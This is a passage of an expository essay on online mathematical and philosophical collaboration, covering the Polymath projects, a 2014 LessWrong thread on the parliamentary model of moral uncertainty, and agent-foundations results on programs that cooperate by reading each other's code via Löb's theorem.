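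They eventually proved a narrower result, that they could beat the barrier when determining whether the number of primes in an interval is odd or even. An odd count guarantees at least one prime, and anyone who finds an interval with an odd count can find a prime by repeatedly cutting the interval in half and keeping the half whose count is odd. But an even count might be zero, and the group had no guaranteed quick way to find an interval with an odd count. The parity problem was a faithful subproblem, since solving it was progress, but it did not lead to a solution of the original problem.

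Polymath7 began in June 2012, after Chris Evans proposed an attack on the Hot Spots conjecture for acute-angled triangles. According to the conjecture, if a thin metal triangle with insulated edges is heated unevenly, its hottest and coldest points typically move to the edge as the temperature evens out. Tao publicised the proposal on the polymath blog, and the project started within days. The wiki records no solution, so a precise conjecture and a well-known supporter were not enough, though it is unclear what the group lacked.

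Polymath5 is more informative because a later proof shows what the participants were missing. They chose the problem with some care. According to *polymath projects 2021* (2021), a post on the polymath blog, Gowers described nine possible projects in 2009, and readers voted in several polls before settling on the Erdős discrepancy problem.

The problem is about infinite sequences of 1s and −1s. In the alternating sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., the running total never goes above 1 or below 0. But every second term is −1, so adding up only those terms gives −1, −2, −3 and so on without limit. Paul Erdős asked whether, for every such sequence and any number *m*, one can choose a spacing *d* so that adding every *d*th term eventually gives a total of at least *m* or at most −*m*.

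The Polymath5 participants worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem mainly in 2010, returned to it briefly in 2012, and then stopped. Tao (2015) completed a proof with three ingredients, two of which came from Polymath5.

1. The Polymath5 participants had used Fourier analysis to reduce the problem to random sequences that are completely multiplicative, meaning that term number *ij* is always the product of terms *i* and *j*. In such a sequence, adding every *d*th term gives the ordinary running total multiplied by the *d*th term, which has size 1. The spacing therefore no longer matters, and the only question is whether the running total stays bounded.
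2. Tao had recently proved an averaged version of the Elliott conjecture, a statement about multiplicative functions. It left only sequences that usually imitate one of a known family of functions, the modulated Dirichlet characters.
3. An argument from Polymath5, which Tao extended, showed that the totals are unbounded in this remaining case.

The group therefore had the beginning and much of the end of the proof, but not the middle. An outline published with Tao's *The Erdős discrepancy problem* describes even the completely multiplicative case as surprisingly hard. Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, credited observations from the project and "important recent developments in analytic number theory", which came after the participants had stopped.

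Tao also had help making the connection. In September 2015 he was working on a different problem when Uwe Stroinski commented on his blog that it might be related to Erdős's problem. Tao told Scientific American that he at first thought the resemblance was superficial. He submitted his paper less than two weeks after Stroinski's comment.

Polymath5 is a counterexample to the simple form of the hopeful argument. It had an exact target, a common mathematical language, checkable steps and a question that never changed. It even had the best kind of faithful subproblem, because solving the multiplicative case would solve the whole problem. It stalled because the participants lacked a theorem. A defender could add the existence of the necessary tools to the list of properties, but people usually learn whether those tools exist only by solving the problem.

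The case is not much stronger evidence for working alone. Tao finished the proof, but Erdős posed the question, the group produced the reduction, and a reader prompted him. The group's results were also modular enough for Tao to use three years after the discussion had ended.

### Polymath9 and one person's idea

In Polymath9, Gowers invited other people to work on an idea that was still changing. The idea was related to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In June 2013 he meant to think about the problem for an hour or two, but he continued for about three months. In his posts, collected in *Archive for the ‘complexity’ Category*, he compared his idea to a virus that survived by mutating. By October it looked very different from his original version.

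One way to prove that P and NP differ would be to find a kind of simplicity that every quickly computable function has and some function in NP lacks. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had found a serious obstacle to this. If certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem, some quickly computable functions look random to every quick test, so no quick test of simplicity can pick them out. Gowers thought a proof from set theory might suggest a way round this. Donald Martin had proved that one player always has a winning strategy in a large class of infinite games by "lifting" each complicated game to a larger, simpler one, so that a winning strategy for the larger game could be turned into one for the original. Gowers looked for a finite version of this technique, and his approach needed some sets to be hard to lift to simple ones.

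He asked the participants to assess whether it was possible to prove complexity bounds this way, rather than giving them a target like those of the earlier projects. He thought the answer was probably no, expected the project to be short, and refused to name it after P versus NP because that would be misleading. He hoped that if the approach failed for a sufficiently general reason, the failure would be worth publishing. In *Polymath9*, Kalai (2013) likewise announced the project as being about "a certain approach he has".

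On 8 January 2014, two months after the launch, Gowers was planning to write that Polymath9 had "basically been a failure". He had been busy with other work for several weeks. That evening Pavel Pudlák emailed him the simple observation that every set can be lifted, in the sense Gowers was using, to a very simple subset of a set that is not much larger. Gowers had been hoping this was false. He wrote that he might have taken "a long, or even infinite, time" to notice it on his own.

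Pudlák did not need to share Gowers's sense of where the idea was going, because Gowers had turned part of it into an exact statement that somebody else could settle. That counts against the strong version of the rival claim, in which one person's view has to guide every stage. The episode still fits a weaker version, in which one person's view has to guide some stages. After Pudlák's observation ruled out one route, Gowers had to consider whether the main goal was still achievable and how to adjust it. The project had also nearly ended because Gowers was thinking about something else. Pudlák wrote by email, so the most useful response came from Gowers's decision to explain his idea in public rather than from a fast exchange of short comments.

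### Who did the work

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of Polymath1's users created most of its content, but almost all users contributed something highly influential. Leadership also played an important role in the project's success.

Gargiulo and colleagues extended the analysis to five projects by collecting every post they could trace from the wiki. They counted all Polymath1 posts up to July 2009, so their totals for that project are larger than those for its first 37 days.

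| Project | Posts | Contributors | Who wrote more innovative posts than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 1,867 | 118 | The most active |
| Polymath4 | 545 | 63 | The most active |
| Polymath5 | 2,586 | 107 | Occasional contributors |
| Polymath8 | 3,363 | 199 | The most active |
| Polymath15 | 1,021 | 57 | The next most active group |

In four of the projects, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In Polymath8, one of the four, about 20 people wrote some 2,700 posts. In Polymath4, the most active fifth wrote about 80 per cent. The most active contributors mostly replied to one another, and occasional contributors also replied to one another more often than expected by chance.

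Across the projects, the number of posts in a day rose roughly as the number of participants to the power 1.46, so days with twice as many participants had about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active contributors also posted more on days when more occasional contributors took part. Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that the occasional contributors made the others more productive. But an exciting development would also make both groups more active at once, and more posts do not necessarily contain more mathematics.

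To measure innovation, they built a dictionary of 25,035 mathematical terms and compared the terms in each post with those in other posts. The similarity of two posts was the number of terms they shared divided by the number of different terms in the two combined. Each post then received the score

*I* = −*ξ* log *ν*,

where *ν* is its average similarity to earlier posts, with more weight on recent ones, and *ξ* is its average similarity to later posts. A high score therefore means that a post introduced terms that were new to the discussion and that others went on to use. The researchers called the top quarter of posts in this ranking innovative. In Polymath5, occasional contributors wrote more of these than their share of all posts would predict, which is the basis for the claim that a single post by an occasional participant can give the work a new direction.

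However, the score measures changes of vocabulary, so a mistaken idea that others spent a week refuting would score higher than a decisive lemma written in familiar terms. Polymath5 was the only one of the five projects that ended without a collective result, so innovation by peripheral participants was not associated with success in this small set. Stroinski's 2015 comment is better evidence that an outsider can redirect a problem, although he made it after the project had ended.

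These figures make it hard to describe Polymath as mathematics without leading individuals. It is less clear what sort of leader a project needs. Tao has said that the leader need not be a famous mathematician, only somebody willing to spend time and energy keeping the discussion organised and coherent. The record doesn't show whether he is right, because Gowers or Tao had a central part in all five projects that produced their own papers. Gowers also led Polymath5 and Polymath9, both of which stalled, so an eminent leader is not enough.

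*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the research projects with the four mini-polymaths, which worked on olympiad problems. The comparison is useful because dozens of people took part in both kinds of project and the format was the same. The main difference was that everybody knew the olympiad problems had solutions within reach. A smaller group dominated the research discussions. Perhaps few people can contribute for long to an open problem, but the research projects also lasted for months, which gave committed participants more time to build up a larger share of the contributions.

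The comments in the research projects also stayed closer to the wording of the original post. Kloumann and colleagues had thought the opposite was likely, since open-ended research might wander. The difference was highly statistically significant, and it held whether they compared comments with the project's first post or with the first post of the current thread. This loosely fits the idea that successful groups keep a stable framing. However, a long technical introduction gives later writers more of the words they need, and people can keep the same words while changing what they think the problem is. The comparison also did not separate research projects that succeeded from those that stalled.

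The same researchers tested whether algorithms and graduate students in applied mathematics could identify breakthroughs from the text, using comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best algorithms did clearly better than simple baselines and about as well as the students. Features of the comment itself were better clues than other people's reactions. The students' difficulty suggests that recognising good ideas, on which two of Gowers's three original arguments depended, takes more than general mathematical training. It does not show that participants failed to recognise good ideas, because the students had not taken part in the discussions.

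### Choosing problems that suit a crowd

Sixteen projects are a small sample, and not an independent one, because the same few people organised many of them and a core of contributors moved from one to the next. The organisers also chose problems they thought would suit the format. Only four of the nine candidates Gowers listed in 2009 later became Polymath projects. Gargiulo and colleagues then selected again by studying projects that had led to publications. A success rate of five in sixteen is also hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary research groups solve comparable problems, since most attempts on famous conjectures fail.

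*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration whose organisers deliberately picked a goal particularly suited to crowds and computers. They took the 4,694 simplest laws that an operation combining two things can obey, and asked which laws imply which others. For example, the rule that *x* combined with *y* equals *y* combined with *x* does not imply that brackets can be moved. In rock, paper, scissors, let two moves combine to give the winner. The order does not matter, but rock with (paper with scissors) gives rock, while (rock with paper) with scissors gives scissors. There were 22,028,942 such questions, and the participants answered all of them between September 2024 and April 2025. The proof-checking language Lean verified every answer, which human moderators could not have done at that scale. General techniques settled most cases,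 but the hardest took several months and about 4,000 lines of code. The project is strong evidence that a crowd can answer millions of separate, checkable questions, but much weaker evidence about how a crowd would do on problems chosen for their importance.

Gowers's latest proposal has some of the same advantages. In March 2026 Gowers, in *Group and semigroup puzzles and a possible Polymath project*, suggested working on words made from the letters *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and their inverses. The letters *c* and *d* can swap places, and for every other pair a string such as *aba* can be replaced by *bab*. The aim is to find out whether some algorithm can always tell if these rules reduce a given word to nothing. He did not know of an answer, though he had only ChatGPT's word for it that the question was open. He envisaged the following cycle:

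1. Write an algorithm that solves such puzzles.
2. Search for a soluble puzzle that defeats it.
3. If the search succeeds, improve the algorithm so that it solves the new puzzle as well as all the old ones, and search again.
4. If the search fails, try to prove that the algorithm always works, and use any gap in the proof to look for a harder puzzle.

Gowers had already been through this cycle a couple of times and had an algorithm that solved everything he tried. It never makes a word longer, so he especially wanted to see a word that can be reduced to nothing only by lengthening it first. Anyone could look for one by playing a browser game he had made with ChatGPT's help. He thought the project could hardly fail, since the participants would end up with either a theorem or a collection of harder puzzles and a better understanding of the group. As of 12 August, Gowers's blog listed no follow-up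 post.

Others hope to revive the method by adding AI. In *Polymath News and AI*, Kalai (2026) announced plans to run such projects with Nissan Hajaj and Ido Kaminer. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a platform on which AI would organise the discussion, contribute ideas and verify proofs. The platform could take over some of the work Gowers and Tao did by hand, but Polymath5 stalled because it lacked a theorem that better moderation would not have supplied.

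## A clear target: the 2014 attempt to run a Polymath on moral uncertainty

Polymath5 stalled for years, but its participants never disagreed about what they were looking for. They could settle the Erdős discrepancy problem either by proving that the totals always grow without limit or by finding a single sequence whose totals stayed bounded. The problem had a target, in that anyone competent could tell whether somebody had solved it. Polymath8 also had a target, even though it had no fixed end point, because everyone agreed that a smaller bound was better than a larger one.

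For many conceptual problems, working out what would count as a solution is part of the problem. In 2014, users of the discussion site LessWrong tried the Polymath method on one such problem, moral uncertainty.

### Problems whose goal is part of the work

A hard problem can still have an exact goal. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, a well-known account of problems that lack one, the early AI researcher Herbert Simon (1973) listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for proposed solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. People must also be able to describe the starting point, the goal and everything in between, know which moves are possible, and express whatever they learn in the same terms. Finally, they must be able to predict accurately what their actions would do in the real world, and to do all this with a practical amount of computation.

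Proving a theorem in formal logic passes the first test if a mechanical proof checker is available. It may fail a later one if the solver needs an idea from outside the original formulation, such as an analogy with another proof. Polymath5 needed such an idea, but other mathematicians could still check the proof once Tao had it.

In Simon's example of designing a house, by contrast, the client gives the architect only a few needs and a budget at the start. Most of the requirements emerge during the work. For example, the architect looks up the coldest likely outdoor temperature only when designing the heating system. Each piece is fairly well defined while the architect is working on it, but there is no test for the whole design, and a late requirement can force the architect to redo a piece that seemed finished.

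Simon thought groups could handle ill-structured problems. He quoted a British official's description of how the navy designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. The Sea Lords set out the speed, range and armour they wanted, and specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling then added their own requirements. About fourteen departments helped settle the details. When their requirements clashed, they agreed on compromises at round-table conferences and sent the design to the Board for approval. Many people can therefore work on a problem while its success conditions are still changing, at least if somebody has the authority to decide which conditions to give up, but nobody in a public comment thread has that authority.

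### The parliamentary model

The LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014) started the experiment. Moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act when you do not know which moral theory is correct. It is a problem in philosophy rather than alignment, though some participants were thinking about AI systems that have to act on several sets of values at once.

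In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the usual theory of decisions under uncertainty could not simply be extended to moral uncertainty. In that theory, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. But according to many moral theories, one should not always maximise expected value. It is also hard to see how to put the values of different theories on one scale, even when those theories all tell people to bring about the best consequences.

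Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. If you think egoism is 90 per cent likely to be true and utilitarianism 10 per cent, you might live selfishly but give part of your income to research on preventing human extinction. The utilitarian delegates would have traded away their influence over everything else to secure that donation.

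In Bostrom and Ord's model, unlike in real parliaments, the delegates believe that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The model therefore creates the incentives of a lottery without the risk that an unpopular option will win.

Bostrom acknowledged that this was far from a complete formal model. He and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda, and they wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully specified how.

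The author of the LessWrong post invited people to formalise the model and compare it with other approaches, and quoted two of the Polymath rules, on private work and on the size of comments. There were three suggested questions:

1. What properties should the model have? One example was Pareto efficiency, which means that no alternative is better for one theory without being worse for another.
2. How exactly should the delegates negotiate?
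3. Are there other approaches that are provably worse than some "nice formalization" of the parliamentary model?

None of these is a clear target like the theorem Gowers started with. The first asks participants to find the success conditions, and nobody can judge an answer to the second without those conditions. Whether a theorem would answer the third depends on which formalisations count as nice.

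### What the commenters contributed

The largest group of comments proposed definitions. One person described a parliament of 100 members voting on ten bills in a known order, with each member giving every bill a number for how much they wanted it to pass. Replies suggested starting with only two members and two bills. They also suggested holding the votes simultaneously, because a fixed order would make some trades impossible to enforce. Another reply pointed out that the value of one bill can depend on whether another passes. For example, a member who is happy to eat cows but not people will turn against the bill "we shouldn't eat people" if parliament has just declared that cows are people.

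Somebody else suggested that delegates should only rank complete lists of decisions from best to worst. Someone replied by explaining why rankings would not be enough. Utilitarian delegates might care far more about you giving 40 per cent of your income to prevent extinction than about you helping old ladies across the road, but a ranking would not record how strong that preference is, so the parliament could not tell which concessions matter to whom.

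A smaller group of comments was about what a solution should achieve. One commenter imagined a single decision between A and B. A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to another that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the more probable theory wins and you choose A. The commenter thought this was a bad outcome and wanted the model to take account of how strongly the delegates felt. But delegates would then have a reason to exaggerate. Others suggested having the delegates negotiate before they knew which decision would come up.

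The post also included two comments from the discussion of Bostrom's 2009 post. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked whether some form of negotiation would correspond to the "right answer", instead of just being an awkward way to get closer to it. A LessWrong commenter explained in reply that this was difficult because writing down a score for the parliament to maximise "would be equivalent to solving the problem". The commenter proposed drawing up several exact descriptions of the problem, choosing the one that best matched people's intuitions, and only then looking for an algorithm that provably satisfied it. This was a sensible plan for finding a target, but the participants did not carry it out.

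The remaining comments proved or calculated something. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, which rank three options as follows:

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

When the parliament chooses between two options at a time, two theories out of three favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so its choices form a cycle. The commenter who posted this adapted a proof from a paper co-written with Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, so the result did not originate in the thread.

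In the other comment copied from the discussion of Bostrom's post, a reader called Harras had pointed out a flaw in the pretend lottery. Suppose five theories each have 16 per cent of the delegates. Each favours a different option, but their delegates care little which of those five options wins, as long as a sixth, X, does not. A sixth theory, with 20 per cent, favours X. Delegates who believe the vote is a lottery see no point in uniting behind one option to stop X, because its chance would still be 20 per cent. They split their votes, and X wins even though you are 80 per cent sure it is a terrible choice. People can check this counterexample even if they disagree about what morality requires. Those who replied suggested several repairs, such as letting delegates approve more than one option, but did not settle on one.

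Another calculation received less attention. One commenter asked whether two ways of bargaining would treat an improbable theory differently. In the example, the possible outcomes fill a quarter-circle of radius 1, where *x* is the value for a theory with 90 per cent credence and *y* is the value for its rival. The commenter's figures were (0.95, 0.28) if the two sides start from a lottery worth (0.9, 0.1) and bargain as equals, and (0.98, 0.16) if they start from zero and the probable theory has nine times the weight. Starting from the lottery therefore seemed better for the improbable theory. But maximising *x*⁹*y*, as the weighted method requires, gives *x*² = 0.9 and an outcome of about (0.95, 0.32), so the improbable theory actually does slightly better under that method. Nobody in the thread noticed the error, which shows that people don't always check a step even when they can.

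### The result about two decisions

The most substantial result came from the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented as owencb. Some participants suspected that the imaginary bargaining was just an elaborate way of putting the theories on a common scale, weighting them by credence and adding up. Cotton-Barratt built an example to test this.

You will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, each with probability one half. You have two moral theories, and the difference that matters more under one theory matters less under the other:

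| | Choosing A over B | Choosing C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Theory I | Better by 2 | Better by 1 |
| Theory II | Worse by 1 | Worse by 2 |

The simple method is structural normalisation, which puts theories on a common scale using only the pattern of values within each one, for example by giving every theory the same range or the same variance. The two theories here are mirror images, so any structural normalisation must scale them equally. If *p* is your credence in theory I, the weighted advantage of A over B is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so A wins if *p* is above 1/3. The advantage of C over D is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, so C wins only if *p* is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, C and D tie.

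For the bargaining method, Cotton-Barratt used the Nash bargaining solution, which another commenter had suggested. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to reach a deal. In this example, the disagreement point was a lottery weighted by credence, so with *p* = 2/3, theory I gets its way on everything with probability 2/3, and theory II does with probability 1/3.

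If each theory's worse option counts as 0, getting its way on everything is worth 1.5 to either theory, the average of 2 and 1. The lottery is therefore worth 1 to theory I and 0.5 to theory II. Another possible deal is to always choose A over B, and to choose C over D with probability *y*.

- Theory I gets 1 + *y*/2, a gain of *y*/2.
- Theory II gets 1 − *y*, a gain of 1/2 − *y*.
- The product of the gains is greatest when *y* = 1/4.

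Both sides do better than under the lottery, with theory I getting 1.125 instead of 1 and theory II getting 0.75 instead of 0.5. Cotton-Barratt assumed without proof that the best deal always includes A. The assumption is correct, because a small move away from A would reduce theory I's gain by four times the percentage that it would increase theory II's.

The disagreement between the methods is clearer just above 2/3, because a tie between C and D is compatible with choosing C a quarter of the time. At a credence of 0.7, any structural normalisation chooses C outright, but bargaining gives C a probability of only 0.325, so a parliament that follows the larger share of the vote would choose D. The bargaining model therefore differs from every structural normalisation. A reply added that, by a theorem of John Harsanyi, the bargain will always match some weighting of the theories after the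 fact, but the weighting may have to change with the credences and the options.

This is the kind of exchange Gowers had hoped for. Cotton-Barratt set up a small example, posted the disagreement point, admitted not knowing how to calculate the solution, and then found a way for one value of *p*. The exchange worked because it addressed an exact question, whether the two procedures always agree. Nobody had to know which procedure was right to answer it.

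Even the figure of 1/4 depended on an unsettled definition, because it comes from giving the two theories equal bargaining power. A commenter elsewhere in the thread had defended equal power but then realised that, if every delegate is a separate bargainer, a theory with twice as many delegates should have twice the weight. With that change, the probability of C is 1/3 at a credence of 2/3, and 0.415 at a credence of 0.7. The two methods still give different results, but the participants had no way to tell which bargaining answer was right.

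### Where the thread got stuck

The disagreement point was a problem throughout. Supporters of the lottery thought it was the natural description of what happens without trade. Others suggested starting from the worst outcome for each theory, or from the life of a typical person who is kind to family, gives a little to charity and tells white lies. Because the delegates were imaginary, the participants could not find out what would happen if talks failed, as real negotiators often can. They had to choose a disagreement point by asking which one gave sensible results, and they had no agreed standard for that.

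Threats raised a similar difficulty. Real negotiators might threaten to adopt a terrible policy to gain an advantage, and Yudkowsky wanted delegates who would not. Other commenters proposed making the delegates reveal their true preferences, or replacing them with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. Such restrictions are easy to stipulate for imaginary delegates, but each one makes the parliament less like a real one, which was supposed to guide everyone's intuitions. People then need some other reason to think its decisions are good.

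Choosing a voting rule was difficult because, by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is exact, but it doesn't determine which condition to give up, so people had to judge which mattered least. One commenter recommended deciding this early. Another was ready to abandon the condition that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. A third objected that some condition of this type was necessary to avoid failures like the one Harras had found.

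The problem closest to AI alignment came from two workshops in Boston associated with MIRI. Participants had considered an AI system that combines several sets of values by something like voting, and that is about to build a more powerful successor. Suppose three sets of values have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the votes. Together, the first two have enough votes to approve a successor that leaves out the third. The participants wanted a voting system that would reliably prevent this, but nothing they tried worked. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, which would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. Someone replied that excluding a set of values was like a majority forming a permanent bloc, and that the delegates might agree in advance never to do it. But delegates who expected a chance to shut out their opponents first might refuse.

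This last problem was closer to a clear target than the three official questions, because people could at least recognise a voting system that failed. It received little discussion.

### What became of the ideas

Later philosophers took up several of the same ideas. Hilary Greaves's undated slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, make the model precise by using Nash bargaining with the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) develops the approach at length. It gives each theory a weight equal to its credence but leaves the disagreement point open, with candidates that include the lottery, the worst outcome for each theory and doing nothing.

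One of their main examples has the same structure as Cotton-Barratt's from 2014. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she considers the two choices together, bargaining leads her to reduce extinction risk and let two die, which is worth 9 out of 10 under each theory. If she considers them separately, there is nothing to trade, and she should flip a coin for each.

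Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered this a serious defect, because people can rarely consider all their decisions together. The 2014 example has the same defect. With a credence of 2/3 in theory I, bargaining over both decisions gives C a probability of 1/4, but if C and D are the only options, the delegates cannot improve on the lottery and C has a probability of 2/3. The recommendation reverses depending on how you divide up your choices. In 2014 this sensitivity had seemed attractive, because it let delegates concede small matters to win large ones.

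Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the simple method of weighting and adding. They later published the work in a philosophy journal as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024).

The 2019 draft does not credit the thread in its text, acknowledgements or references. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored applying bargaining theory to moral uncertainty, and the few comments in the thread hardly amount to an exploration. A footnote credits Cotton-Barratt with the idea of investigating Nash bargaining. Cotton-Barratt had described it in the thread as somebody else's suggestion, but may well have thought of it earlier. Still, readers could not learn from the draft that a public discussion had already considered the idea.

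Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, did not cite the thread either, though they thanked Cotton-Barratt for a separate point. They returned to voting and recommended Bostrom's arrangement, in which delegates vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Harras's counterexample was aimed at this rule. Newberry and Ord did not discuss the problem of delegates splitting their votes, but they did present the circle of preferences among A, B and C as a major defect. Considering every decision of a lifetime at once would remove it, but would be far too complicated to give practical guidance.

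Newberry and Ord saw the parliament as a "family of possible solutions" and thought specifying it fully might be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. So seven years after the thread, one of the model's inventors still had not fully specified it.

Some people interested in the model did know of the thread. A 2019 question, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist*, linked to it, but the questioner had found no paper that developed the idea. One commenter complained that philosophers had done very little work on a central open problem in the model. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Michael Plant (2022) wrote that only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had discussed internal bargaining so far.

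### Did the format fail, or did it do early work?

The experiment may have failed because it had no target, which fits the pattern of the comments well. Participants made quick progress when somebody asked whether two procedures always agreed, and they suggested repairs when they saw how a voting rule could go wrong. They stopped when they had to choose between a lottery and the status quo as the disagreement point, or between two of Arrow's conditions. Each choice changed what later contributions had to achieve, so people who chose differently could not build on one another's work.

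However, the thread also lacked a coordinator like Gowers or Tao. Nobody gathered the results into an agreed list of definitions and open questions, or stated which version of the model the group would study next. A coordinator could have chosen the lottery as a provisional disagreement point and moved on. The lack of a clear target made a coordinator more necessary, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

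The other reading is that the thread was an early step in finding a target. Nash bargaining, credence-based weights, the rival disagreement points and the two-decision example all appear in both the thread and the later papers. But this doesn't show that they came from the thread. Cotton-Barratt took part in both and could have brought the ideas to LessWrong rather than found them there, as happened with the circular preferences. Harras had also already posted the vote-splitting counterexample in the discussion of Bostrom's original post.

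Later work also weakens the case against the format, because professional philosophers with years to work on the problem did not agree on a success condition either. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) based another bargaining account on the intuition that the resources you devote to an option should be proportional to your credence in the theories that recommend it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had considered a similar preference for splitting a charitable budget, and doubted that it counted in favour of bargaining. Eleven years after the LessWrong post put the question first on its list, the two groups still disagreed about what a theory of moral uncertainty should do.

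## A shared language: agent-foundations results that several people built

The commenters on moral uncertainty disagreed about what a moral parliament should achieve, but could still work out what Nash bargaining recommends because they all meant the same thing by the term. Agent foundations, whose researchers borrow much of their vocabulary from mathematical logic, is a fuller test of what a shared language can do for a group.

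### When a group can recognise a right answer

In his 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery*, Nielsen argued that online collaboration works only among people with a "shared praxis", a common body of knowledge and techniques. Gilding's *A networker's manifesto for open research* (2012) lists fine arts, politics and most of economics among the fields that lack one. People in those fields cannot agree on the nature of the problem, so online tools do not help them think better as a group. *Notes on Reinventing Discovery* (Scattered Thoughts, 2016) accepts the general point but suggests that people with different aims could still share resources. For example, architects with different tastes can all draw on one pool of designs.

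In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions under which a group will adopt a correct answer that only one member has found.

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, such as algebra.
2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system. A single equation with two unknowns fails this condition.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the correct solution when somebody proposes it.
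4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mathematics problems can meet all four of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability, so one correct member should be enough for a group to adopt the right answer. In philosophy, people often disagree about the conceptual system itself, and it may be unclear whether they have enough information to settle the question. Under Laughlin and Ellis's theory, a less demonstrable answer needs more supporters before a group adopts it, so a correct philosopher would need more allies.

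Shared praxis is a property of a field, whereas these conditions apply to a particular group working on a particular problem. Mathematicians have an excellent common language, for example, but a discussion of mathematics can still fail if many of the participants never learned it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two people each write a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. If both programs cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against either move, defecting earns one more point than cooperating, so the usual advice is to defect.

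In the 1980s the economists R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit this program, but it defects against a program that behaves the same way and is written slightly differently.

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it, posted a less fragile idea in *AI cooperation in practice*. Yudkowsky had proposed an informal strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Slepnev turned this into a program that searches every proof up to some enormous length and cooperates if it finds one showing that both programs will make the same choice. He thought two such programs would cooperate with each other, but he had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that his proof of this was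 probably wrong or incomplete.

Some readers did not know the logic either, and many could not yet recognise that the answer in front of them was correct. Several insisted that a simpler version of the program would fail to find its proof, and one compared it to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Others raised good technical questions, such as whether the intermediate proofs would fit within the length limit. One reader complained that people kept voting for mistaken criticisms after others had refuted them, while accurate replies got little support, but later added that voters had mostly corrected this.

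Slepnev's group also lacked some academic vocabulary. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had studied programs that read each other's code, under the name "program equilibrium". Slepnev and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire both searched for earlier work but missed Tennenholtz's because they used the wrong keywords. Slepnev later found it by accident.

### Why two such programs cooperate

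In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) present FairBot, a simpler version of Slepnev's program. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs and proofs. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

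It is less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each is waiting for a proof about the other, so it seems possible for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the question. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only if it can prove P itself. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence.

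1. Assume that PA proves □P → P. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P".
2. Suppose PA proves S. Then PA proves "if PA proves S, then P". It also proves that S is provable, because PA can check any proof. Putting these together, PA proves P.
3. So if PA proves S, it proves P, and by the assumption P is then true. In symbols, □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, and the reasoning so far can be done within PA. So PA proves S, proves that S is provable, and therefore proves P.

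Take two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. From the programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Any proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
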